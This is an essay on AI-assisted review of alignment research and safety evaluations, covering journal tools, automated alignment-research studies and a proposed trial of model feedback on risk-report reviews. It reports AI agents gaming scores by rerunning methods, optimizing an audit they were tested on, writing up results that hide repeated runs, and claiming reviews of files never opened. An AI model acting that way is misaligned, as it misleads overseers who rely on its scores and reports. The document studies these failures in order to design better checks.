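Much alignment research never goes through a conference. The Alignment Journal, a new journal for the field, describes it as scattered across traditional journals, machine learning conferences, workshops, preprints, technical reports and online forums. A few popular forum posts attract close scrutiny, but most informal work gets no in-depth review by an expert. A language model can't give feedback on a review that nobody has written, so for a typical forum post the choice is between an AI review and no review.

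Experts are scarce even for formal submissions. Soon after the Alignment Journal opened, its front page listed four papers that needed nine reviewers in total and had three. This is a tiny sample from a new journal, but the journal does pay its reviewers. Under a tentative schedule from before the launch, a reviewer would receive $600 for a standard review of a 20-page paper if the review arrived within three weeks.

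The field also has fewer settled standards. It draws on machine learning, decision theory, philosophy and game theory, and a reviewer from one of these may not know what counts as a good argument in another. One of the four papers gives a mathematical model of when imperfect alignment training leads to catastrophe. Another reviews the limits of proposed methods for controlling a superintelligent AI. The ICLR agent often asked reviewers to name missing baselines, which would not help reviewers of either paper, who have to decide whether its assumptions are realistic.

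AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now run experiments and write up the results. A project called Mirror publishes interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) conducted and written entirely by language models. Someone who relies on such a paper can't assume that its author understood the question, as they usually would with an experienced researcher.

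### The Alignment Journal's tools

The Alignment Journal has published plans for several automated tools. The first priority is a tool that checks new submissions for problems an editor can quickly confirm, before the papers go to reviewers. The editors think models are good at finding low-level mistakes but still limited at questions that require understanding a long document as a whole. At first, only the editor would see the results. If the check proves accurate, the journal might return flagged papers automatically and let authors resubmit after considering the criticism.

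A second tool suggests reviewers. Language models suit this task because they can translate between the vocabularies of different fields, and an editor can easily dismiss a bad suggestion. The journal may also buy an AI review of each paper from a commercial service, for about $30 each. Reviewers would see the AI review only after submitting their own first report, so that it doesn't influence what they look for.

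In the longer term, a journal could use a language model to give feedback on draft reviews, as in the ICLR trial, but with editors reading the suggestions before reviewers receive them. This would have been impractical at ICLR, where spending five minutes on each of the 18,946 sets of feedback would have taken almost 1,600 hours. A journal with a few dozen papers could do it, and its editors would learn how often the suggestions are wrong, which nobody has measured.

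The journal says it is putting this later because alignment researchers already use AI heavily, and it prefers tools that they can't easily replicate. Any reviewer can paste a draft into a chatbot. ICLR reviewers could do that too, but feedback they hadn't requested still led to about 13 more updated reviews per 100.

The journal is also watching a proposal by Allen-Zhu and Xu to have a model arbitrate between authors and reviewers. They rank four tasks from hardest to easiest: writing a paper, reviewing it, auditing a review, and judging a discussion in which both sides have made their case. They argue that models already judge such discussions reliably and are getting close on auditing reviews. The peer review evidence roughly fits this ranking, since Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues could settle far more of reviewers' claims from the discussion than from the paper.

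It is unclear which of these tools are in use. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced on 22 October that submissions were open and listed an "LLM-assisted workflow" as one of the journal's three main innovations. Before the launch, the editors had been trying out models to recommend reviewers and called the results promising. The front page mentions paid reviewers and published review summaries but no AI tools, and the journal does not seem to have released any results.

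### Automated alignment researchers

An expert's opinion matters less when an experiment can settle whether an idea works. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a paper from a fellowship program at Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how far AI agents could get on problems of this kind. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train away ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

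Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, and trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark *b*, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

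The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 60% of the gap on one benchmark, 50% on another and none on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 37% but a geometric mean of zero. This discourages methods that improve only one benchmark.

For comparison, 28 people took up to eight hours to propose a method. Each had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and had published a paper on at least one of the failures. They contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best agent-designed method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the human ideas. Starting the agents from a human idea did not change how well they did.

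The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents' result for each failure was the best of about 150 scored methods, while people supplied about four ideas per failure and could not revise them after seeing a score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. An expert with 150 attempts would surely have done better. The agents cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for the researchers. The result is good evidence that cheap, rapid search beats one-off expert proposals when scores come back within an hour, but weaker evidence that the agents have better ideas.

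Chen and colleagues checked the winning methods in three ways. They tested them on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. They ran Petri, a behavioural audit in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation. The methods reduced bad behaviour in almost every case. Finally, they applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement persisted.

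In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier given agents a different measurable problem, which was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Those agents also outperformed human researchers.

### Judgements that a score leaves open

With these scores, people did not have to judge 1,601 proposed methods one at a time. They still had to do some review, but at an earlier stage. Someone had to decide that the benchmarks measured deception or sycophancy, and the team read about 25 test items and 25 model responses by hand before admitting each benchmark.

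The check on general abilities shows how much can depend on such choices. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on an ability test lay entirely below the original model's. The tests were short, so a drop of up to about 11 points could pass. On the test of following instructions, scores fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop could be due to chance, but if training had no effect and the ten results were independent, the probability that all ten would fall is about one in a thousand. Chen and colleagues disclose the drops in an appendix and write that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged. Someone who read only that the methods preserve general capability would get too favorable an impression, so a good checker, human or machine, should ask about the drops.

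Some agents also cheated, most often by rerunning the same method to get a better score by chance. A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases (2.4%). Only one of these entries reached the top three for its problem, and none became a reported result. The 2.4% rate is probably a minimum, because Claude Opus 4.8 made the final judgement on each suspected case and the agents ran on the same model.

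If no benchmark measures a failure, the agents have no score to improve. The study also did not test whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks. In a follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and brought its alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The agent was optimizing the Petri audit itself, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

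### Write-ups by AI agents

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, found the same element of chance. Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique, then compared the results with a recent human technique that neither model had seen. After adjusting for training time, they credited Sol's method with 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

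The agents' reports made the research look better than it was. Both agents had repeated near-identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance, and their transcripts show that they knew this. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol didn't mention them. Both agents described their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had built on. Owen and Bye note that the reports weren't directly untrue. They conclude that a person would have to check all of the research carefully, which removes part of the benefit of having an agent do it.

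Feedback of the ICLR kind would be little use here. It could make a reviewer's question about the results more precise, but the reviewer couldn't learn from the write-up that Sol had picked the best of several identical runs. The reviewer would need the experiment logs, which evaluators working inside an AI company may be able to get but a journal's reviewer usually can't. Other work also suggests that checking the write-up isn't enough. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers and stresses the limits of checking only the final manuscript. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes an experiment in which agents reviewed each other's studies and checked them reliably when they ran the code.

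In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a more open-ended test. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 with six days and $3,000 of model use, and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. One question, about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, was close to alignment research. Two researchers at the UK AI Security Institute helped set it up and review the result.

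The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering, but they tested promising ideas on small, hand-made datasets, dropped them too early and presented the failures as findings. The persona agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but committed to a method after five hours. Reviewers might be harsh when they know they are grading an AI on a question they have answered themselves. Still, one reviewer mainly objected that a few failed attempts can't show that no method would work, and that objection doesn't depend on who wrote the paper.

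The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same faults as the human reviewers. The human reviewer of the persona paper complained that the main traits "appear hand-picked", and the agent's own final review also called them hand-picked. But the AI reviews listed fatal problems like this one among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They responded to criticism of their methods by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Accurate criticisms are therefore not enough unless someone ranks them by severity.

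Overall verdicts from models look less dependable than their individual criticisms. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' internal reviewer never recommended acceptance, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that it might have rejected anything. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an external tool, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that this tool "cannot be trusted in isolation". Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge the soundness of 1,099 machine learning proposals and found a pervasive bias toward optimism. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes in the question's setup can produce very different verdicts on novelty.

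Agents that check other work can also overstate what they have done. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. In two thirds of the runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four fifths of those it didn't tell the user. So in slightly more than half of all runs, the review was incomplete and the agent didn't say so. Those runs missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file. Skipped files are easy to detect from a log of the files the agent opened.

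### Comparisons with expert judgement

The best comparison of models with paid experts outside the natural sciences comes from The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of working papers in economics and social science. In *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 Pro rated 60 of these papers on the same seven criteria as the experts, using a single prompt and no other tools. Its ranking of the papers by overall quality agreed with the experts' rankings at least as well as those rankings agreed with each other.

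This does not quite show that the model is as accurate as an expert. If the model and the experts make unrelated mistakes, equal agreement implies equal accuracy. But if they all overrate polished writing, for example, they will agree more without recognizing good research any better. GPT-5 Pro also bunched its ratings toward the middle of the scale and did not consistently find the concerns that experts had raised. That may be acceptable to an editor who wants a second opinion on average quality, but it is a worse fault when the aim is to find the one paper with a dangerous mistake.

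The Unjournal also tracked how authors responded to evaluations, which few studies of review do. Of 57 evaluations, 16 received a formal written reply and at least five led to clear, substantive revisions. An alignment venue could easily track the same outcomes.

The idea that a model's criticism can help a person judge difficult work predates these systems. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI trained models to criticize summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found more flaws. In 2024, OpenAI applied the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these false problems than the model did alone.

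Models have become much better at the first half of that job. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measures how many known errors models detect in papers that evaluate public policies. The best models found about 30% of them eighteen months earlier, about 83% by February 2026, and 99% by July. The 99% figure is for papers with a single known error. The researchers measured false alarms on an earlier model, so it is unclear how many sound passages the newest one would flag.

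Unlike the OpenAI experiments, this benchmark tests the model without a person. High recall helps a journal only if an editor can tell which flags are correct, which is harder in a field where experts disagree about what counts as an error. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, distinguishes integrity checks from quality checks, which are easily confused. Integrity checks test whether a paper is what it claims to be, for instance whether its citations exist and its code reproduces its numbers. Quality checks use signs such as preregistration or robustness to judge whether the science is good. Hullman argues that nobody has found a set of signs that reliably identifies good science, and that authors will shift their effort toward whatever the AI reviewer rewards. The Alignment Journal's planned check on new submissions is safest if it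 stays with integrity checks.

### Shared blind spots

A journal short of experts might have several models check each paper. If three models each catch 60% of errors and miss errors independently, all three will miss 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the errors.

Now suppose that a quarter of errors are invisible to all three models, and that each catches 80% of the rest. Each still catches 60% overall (0.75 × 0.8), so a test of one model at a time would give the same result as before. Together, though, they miss

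$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.2^3 = 0.256$$

or 25.6%, four times as many. Adding a fourth model of the same kind lowers this only to 25.1%. Adding a person who catches just 30% of errors, but catches the invisible ones as often as the others, lowers it to 17.9%. A weak checker with different blind spots is worth more than another strong one with the same blind spots. (These rates are invented.)

One way to detect the problem is to plant known errors and compare which ones two models catch. In this example, the second model would catch 80% of the errors that the first caught, rather than the 60% expected if their misses were independent. But the comparison fails if the planted errors are all of the visible kind, as they may be when a model writes them. Each checker would then catch 80% of the planted errors, the three together would miss only 0.8%, and their misses would look independent. The true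 miss rate would be 32 times as high. So high scores on planted errors, including the 99% for policy papers, deserve some caution.

Nobody knows what share of errors in alignment research is invisible, but it is unlikely to be zero, given how often AI reviewers of scientific papers repeat each other's criticisms. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and ruled on suspected cheating, so an error in its understanding could have passed all three stages. The team also used the operating system to block the agents' access to the unseen benchmark, a protection that fails in different circumstances because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

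### Which conference findings carry over

| Finding from conferences | Does it apply to alignment research? |
|---|---|
| Feedback leads more reviewers to revise | Probably, and perhaps more strongly, since an editor can follow up with a paid reviewer |
| Feedback makes vague comments more specific | For experimental papers, yes; for conceptual ones, only with new instructions |
| Models often misjudge whether a reviewer's claim is false | Yes, and perhaps more often, because fewer claims have an agreed answer |
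| Readers overrate long reviews | Yes, since this comes from the readers and not the field |
| Reviewers are lukewarm about unrequested advice | Unclear, because alignment researchers use AI more and the journal pays them |
| Feedback leaves average scores about the same | Unknown, and a small journal couldn't detect a change |
| AI reviews find technical errors but judge importance poorly | Yes, and the weakness matters more |
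| AI reviewers repeat each other | Yes, since the models are the same |
| Authors correct reviewers' mistakes in the rebuttal | Often not |
| Checking costs a few dollars per paper | Yes, unless the checker has to rerun large experiments |

Losing the rebuttal matters most, because authors can use it to answer false criticisms that a feedback system misses. Forum posts have comments but no required exchange with a reviewer. An AI agent may not defend its work either. Kirgis and colleagues' agents mostly fell back on caveats, which would satisfy a critic whether or not the criticism was correct. A system that checks AI-written research therefore needs to question reviewers' claims more readily, and it needs someone other than the author to decide whether the reviewer or the paper is right.

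Requests for detail would also need to change. A specific criticism of a conceptual paper names the assumption that fails and describes a case where it fails. A builder could quickly add that to the instructions, but it would be harder to tell whether the model follows them well, because there is no collection of labelled reviews of alignment papers comparable to the collections Sadallah and colleagues and Purkayastha and colleagues built.

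A trial would need 1,600 reviews per group to detect a modest improvement. With two groups and two reviewers per paper, that means 1,600 papers, far more than a new alignment journal will handle in its first years. Its editors will have to learn mostly from reading individual cases closely, as Kirgis and colleagues did with two cases.

### A hopeful and a sceptical reading

An optimist can point out that alignment research has the most to gain because much of it now gets no expert review. A model that finds most statistical and coding errors for a few dollars would be better than no review, even if it raised many false alarms. Detection rates have risen so fast that results from 2025 are a poor guide to current models. Agents can already make progress on measurable problems faster than experts can propose ideas, and each new benchmark makes measurable another question that used to require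 judgement. Small venues can also have a person read every suggestion, which ICLR could not do.

A sceptic would reply that models seldom find the errors that matter most in alignment research. AI reviewers have been weakest at judging importance and meaning, such as whether a benchmark for deception measures deception, or whether a theorem's assumptions could hold for a real system. These are also the questions on which the fewest people could correct them. If several models miss the same kind of error, a paper containing it can pass every automatic check and look more reliable than one that nobody checked. Editors with too few reviewers will be tempted to accept that pass in place of a human review.

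Language models seem able to check code, statistics and whether the reported numbers match the experiments, provided that they get the code and logs and someone confirms that they used them. For judging the choice of question, benchmark and assumptions, the evidence is stronger against relying on them than for it, although the evidence against comes mostly from other fields and partly from older models. A sensible editor would have models check the code, statistics and numbers now, and ask the paid reviewers to spend the hours saved on the question, benchmark and assumptions.

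## Designing a trial of model feedback on safety evaluations

Nobody appears to have run a randomized trial of model feedback on safety evaluations. The design below is an untested proposal based on the conference evidence, including the gaps in the ICLR trial.

Outside evaluators already write documents that resemble peer reviews. An AI company publishes a risk report arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and an evaluator reviews the argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. A language model could comment on drafts of such reviews.

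### Judgements that feedback could address

In one of these reviews, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about the model's use inside the company. METR found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also criticized the sample size and pointed out that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence from outside the report, such as its own tests of the model.

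A model could help more with some of these judgements than others. Anyone with the survey data can confirm a miscount, but deciding whether the risk is low despite a weak report is much harder. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such questions rarely have an agreed answer. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control.

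Evaluators also endorse claims in their reviews, which conference reviewers do less often. In its reviews, METR summarizes the company's case and states whether it agrees. If a draft review repeats a wrong figure, the model can question that sentence without adding a criticism of its own. The ICLR agent had instructions to ignore summaries, which a builder would have to change.

### What embedded evaluators may publish

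Some evaluators now work inside the companies they assess. A METR team began working at Anthropic in October with access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can require the team's six members to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But it can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

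Redactions can still remove most of the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted evidence.

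OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Many safety researchers told NPR that the program falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The terms differ between teams. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) each describe that team's arrangement, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms.

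| Evaluator | Arrangement | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Findings from talks with employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
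| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full findings |

A model's comments on a draft would often quote confidential evidence, so the company could redact them too. Outsiders might then learn only how many suggestions the evaluator received and accepted. The model would also have to run on the company's secure systems, and the easiest choice would be one of the company's own models. At Anthropic, for example, Claude would be commenting on criticism of its own developer, which is a conflict of interest even if its comments are fair.

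Giving the model only public documents would avoid this but make the feedback worse. For its review of the February report, METR also used confidential evidence from its previous review, which covered a different Anthropic report. That evidence included five passages missing from the earlier report's public version, a draft internal review of that report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A model without such material might question claims for which METR had good evidence.

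The main trial should use invented risk reports and supporting data, so that anyone could take part and the organizers could publish everything. A smaller study inside a company could check whether the results hold for real reports.

### Choosing the problems and planting the errors

The organizers would first decide what the model should flag. They have reason to keep the list short, since Purkayastha and colleagues' system found more real problems only by raising far more false alarms. The list could start with figures that don't match the data, claims that go beyond the evidence, and criticisms that the company's report already answers. Hullman recommends that builders specify what each signal is supposed to reveal, on what assumptions, and how it should affect a decision. For instance, a mismatched figure should lead the evaluator to recount, and a small sample should lead them to judge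 how much the survey can support.

Next, the organizers would plant about five known errors in each invented report. No published test shows whether feedback made conference reviews more correct, and seeded errors would fill that gap. METR's findings suggest good examples:

- The company counts a missing survey answer as "no".
- It draws a firm conclusion from a handful of respondents.
- Its argument rules out full automation of research but ignores a large speed-up before that point.

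People who have reviewed real risk reports should write these errors. At AAAI a language model wrote the errors, but models may too easily find errors that a model wrote. Two other experts should independently confirm that each one is an error.

The reports also need some correct passages that look suspicious, such as percentages that add up to more than 100 because respondents could choose several answers. Without them, the trial would measure little besides recall, as AAAI's benchmark did. If an evaluator calls a correct passage wrong, the trial should count that as a false claim.

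### Assigning evaluators and sending the feedback

The organizers should randomize by evaluator, so that all of a person's work is in the same group. This prevents the leakage between groups that was possible at ICLR, where many reviewers probably had reviews in both. Evaluators in the same organization should also avoid discussing the reports until the trial ends.

Evaluators should know from the start whether they will receive model feedback, so that the trial can measure the effect of expecting a check, which the ICLR trial couldn't. People in the control group may then try less hard if they feel they are missing out. That drawback seems acceptable, since a real evaluator would know that the tool was coming.

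The control group should receive a plain reminder to reread the draft for unsupported claims. ICLR's control group got no such reminder, so it is unclear how much the content of the feedback mattered. Both groups should have the same paid hour for revision, which would also address the ICLR reviewers' complaint that feedback came when they thought they had finished.

The feedback should arrive after the evaluator has a complete draft but before the company sees it. This lets the evaluator form an independent view first and lets the organizers compare the draft with the final version. This step would fit into real evaluations. METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report went through several revisions, as did the report. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote private reports, and the companies approved what it could disclose before the public version came out.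 Only the evaluator should see the feedback, since a company could use a mistaken flag to dispute an unwelcome criticism.

### Scoring the final reviews

The main outcome is the share of planted errors that the final review correctly identifies, and the second is the number of false claims in that review. Review length should not count, because padding reviews raised their ratings at NeurIPS.

Experts should score the reviews without knowing which group each came from. They should judge each criticism separately instead of rating the whole review, so that length has less influence on the scores. Two experts should score every criticism without seeing each other's answers, a safeguard that the ICLR team's hand labels lacked.

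Checking ten criticisms in each of 238 reviews, the number worked out below, would take two experts roughly 600 to 750 hours at the pace of the scientists in Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study. A model could match the criticisms to the list of planted errors, but people should decide whether a criticism is false, since models have done badly at that.

The analysis should compare everyone assigned to feedback with everyone assigned to the reminder, including evaluators who never open the feedback and those whose feedback fails a reliability test. At ICLR, excluding reviews that were assigned to feedback but got none would have removed 3,521 reviews, all from the feedback group.

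### How many evaluators a trial needs

Suppose evaluators find 25% of the planted errors without feedback and 35% with it. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), with a 5% chance of a false positive when there is none. The number of independent observations needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

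where $p_1$ is 0.25, $p_2$ is 0.35 and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.30. The result is about 329. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power.

If each report contained one error, the trial would need 329 evaluators in each group. With five errors per report, each evaluator provides five observations, but they aren't independent. Someone who skims the report will probably miss most of the errors, and a careful statistician may find nearly all. The number of observations therefore has to rise by a factor called the design effect:

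$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of errors per report, and *ρ* measures how similar one evaluator's results are across errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all found or all missed). With five errors and a *ρ* of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the trial needs 593 observations per group instead of 329. Each evaluator provides five observations, so each group needs 119 evaluators, or 238 in total.

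| Errors per report | Evaluators per group, ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 329 | 329 | 329 |
| 5 | 93 | 119 | 198 |
| 10 | 63 | 93 | 181 |
| 20 | 48 | 79 | 173 |

Each additional planted error reduces the number of evaluators needed by less than the one before. However many errors a report contains, each group needs at least 329 × *ρ* evaluators, which is 66 when *ρ* is 0.2. Evaluators would also soon notice that a report with 20 errors was unrealistic.

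Nobody knows *ρ* for this task. It could be high, since most reviewers at ICLR used either several suggestions or none. A beta-binomial model, which is standard for clustered yes-or-no data, gives a correlation of about 0.75 when fitted roughly to the published averages. Errors found should be less clustered, because evaluators who ignore the feedback will still have found some errors on their own. A pilot with 20 or 30 people would give a rough estimate of *ρ*.

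The ten-point gain is also optimistic unless most evaluators use the feedback. At ICLR, reviewers updated 22% of the reviews assigned to receive feedback. If evaluators revised at that rate, those who revised would have to find about 70% of the errors, up from 25%, to raise the group's average by ten points. If the gain were only five points, the required 329 observations would rise to 1,251, before allowing for clustering. The paid hour for revision is therefore important to the trial's chances of detecting an effect.

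### Getting enough evidence from a small field

The METR team at Anthropic and the Apollo team at OpenAI have twelve members between them. Suppose all twelve joined, six in each group, and each checked five reports with five errors apiece. If *ρ* were 0.2 across all of a person's errors, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 25 percentage points. Such a trial could easily miss a doubling of the share of errors found. Waiting for real reviews wouldn't help, since collecting 238 at METR's recent rate would take more than 40 years.

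Several organizations could pool their results instead, using the same reports and scoring rules. Each should randomize its own staff so that differences in skill between organizations aren't mistaken for an effect of feedback. Academic researchers and reviewers from the Alignment Journal could also take part, though the organizers should check whether feedback affects them and professional evaluators differently. Pooling would also speed up recruitment, whereas a small trial that recruited for three years would end up testing a model no longer in use.

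Measuring each evaluator twice can also reduce the number of evaluators needed. Every evaluator first reviews one report without feedback, and then the organizers randomize them for a second report. The analysis adjusts each person's second score for their first. If the two scores have a correlation *r*, the number of evaluators needed falls by a fraction of about *r*². A correlation of 0.6 reduces it by about 36%, from 119 people per group to 77.

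This is better than giving each person one report with feedback and one without in random order, because people who got feedback first might apply its lessons to the next report. It takes 308 reviews in total instead of 238, which is probably worthwhile because experts are scarcer than money. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen, Wen and Kirchner used for safety researchers, 308 eight-hour reviews would cost about $370,000. By comparison, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

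### Varying who sees the machine's assessment

Planted errors can't show how feedback affects real reports, whose errors nobody knows in advance. Gans proposes a journal experiment that doesn't require knowing a paper's true quality. The journal randomly varies whether neither, one or both of a paper's reviewers receive the machine's assessment, then compares how much the reviewers disagree in each case.

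The same experiment could work with two evaluators reviewing each risk report. Suppose that each finds 25% of the errors alone, independently of the other, and that the model leads anyone who receives its assessment to the same 13% or so of the errors. (The numbers are invented and rounded.)

| Who receives it | Average evaluator finds | The pair finds | Only one of the two finds |
|---|---|---|---|
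| Neither | 25% | 44% | 38% |
| One | 30% | 51% | 43% |
| Both | 35% | 51% | 33% |

Giving the assessment to the second evaluator improves that person's review but adds nothing to what the pair finds. It also reduces disagreement, which could be mistaken for a gain in accuracy. Gans argues that giving the assessment to just one reviewer can be the best policy, and this example shows why. The case for that policy is stronger if the model makes mistakes, because two evaluators who both accept a false claim will seem to confirm each other.

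Gans considers machine assessments of the paper, which are identical for every reviewer. Feedback on a draft depends on what the evaluator has written, so two evaluators would probably receive less similar advice. The trial with invented reports could measure this overlap by assigning pairs of evaluators to the three conditions. Researchers inside a company could measure only disagreement, and the trial's results would help them tell whether evaluators who disagree less are finding more errors or just the same ones as each other. Comparing pairs would require more people than the basic trial, so it should come second.

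### What to disclose about the tool

CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, has a good format for disclosing its use of AI tools. *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) answers the same six questions about each tool. None of the tools comments on reviews, but the questions would also suit one that does.

| CHI's question | A possible answer for the trial's tool |
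|---|---|
| What problem are we trying to solve? | Evaluators sometimes repeat wrong figures or make claims that the evidence doesn't support |
| What does the tool do? | It questions particular sentences in a finished draft and quotes the evidence |
| What does it not do? | It doesn't write the review, judge the company or contact the company |
| Where does human judgment enter? | The evaluator decides on every suggestion and remains responsible for the review |
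| How have we tested it? | The trial's results, including false claims and the errors that the tool missed |
| What are its known limitations and safeguards? | Which evidence it couldn't see, which company made the model, and where it ran |

Cox and colleagues write that a "human in the loop" is not enough unless organizers also explain who sees the output and what happens when the person and the machine disagree. In a safety evaluation, the evaluator's view should prevail, but an evaluator who rejects a suggestion about a factual error should write a short private note explaining why. Someone could later use the notes to find out how often the tool was right.

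A company would have little reason to redact most of these answers, because they describe the tool rather than the evidence. Transluce already plans to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. An evaluator could also report whether a model commented on the draft and how many of its suggestions led to changes.

### Results that should stop the deployment

Before the trial begins, the organizers should publish their stopping rules, the most important of which should concern false claims. With five errors per report, a ten-point gain in the share of errors found means that each review finds half an error more on average. If control reviews contain about one false claim each, with typical random variation, then with 119 reviews per group the organizers could measure a change in that number to within about 0.25. If they found no average increase, they could therefore rule out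 an increase of more than about 0.25 false claims per review, which is half the benefit. If the confidence interval includes an increase as large as the benefit, nobody should deploy the tool.

Some evaluators will correctly identify a planted error when drafting their review, then delete or soften the criticism after reading the feedback. The trial should count these cases separately. One ICLR reviewer turned an objection into a suggestion for future work, which may have been fair in that case, but the same change in a safety review could hide a serious problem. If evaluators in the feedback group drop valid criticisms more often than the control group does, the tool should not be put into use, even if the total number of errors found rises.

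A third reason to stop would be that feedback makes evaluators worse at finding errors the model misses. The organizers can identify such errors beforehand by running the model on drafts from a pilot. If evaluators with feedback find fewer of them than the control group does, they are probably relying on the model to catch errors it can't detect. This would be especially worrying if other evaluators used the same model.

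The organizers should also compare the overall verdicts. If feedback from a company's own model makes evaluators more favorable to that company without making their reviews more accurate, evaluators should stop using that model. Using models from two companies and reports attributed to each would help distinguish favoritism from a general tendency to soften criticism. In any study with real reports, if the tool exposes confidential evidence even once to someone without access, the organizers should halt its use until they understand the cause.

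If the trial rules out a gain of even five points, the evaluators' hour would be better spent on something else. An inconclusive result is more likely because there are so few evaluators. That result would justify another trial, or voluntary use by evaluators who keep their original drafts, but not making the feedback a required step in safety evaluations.
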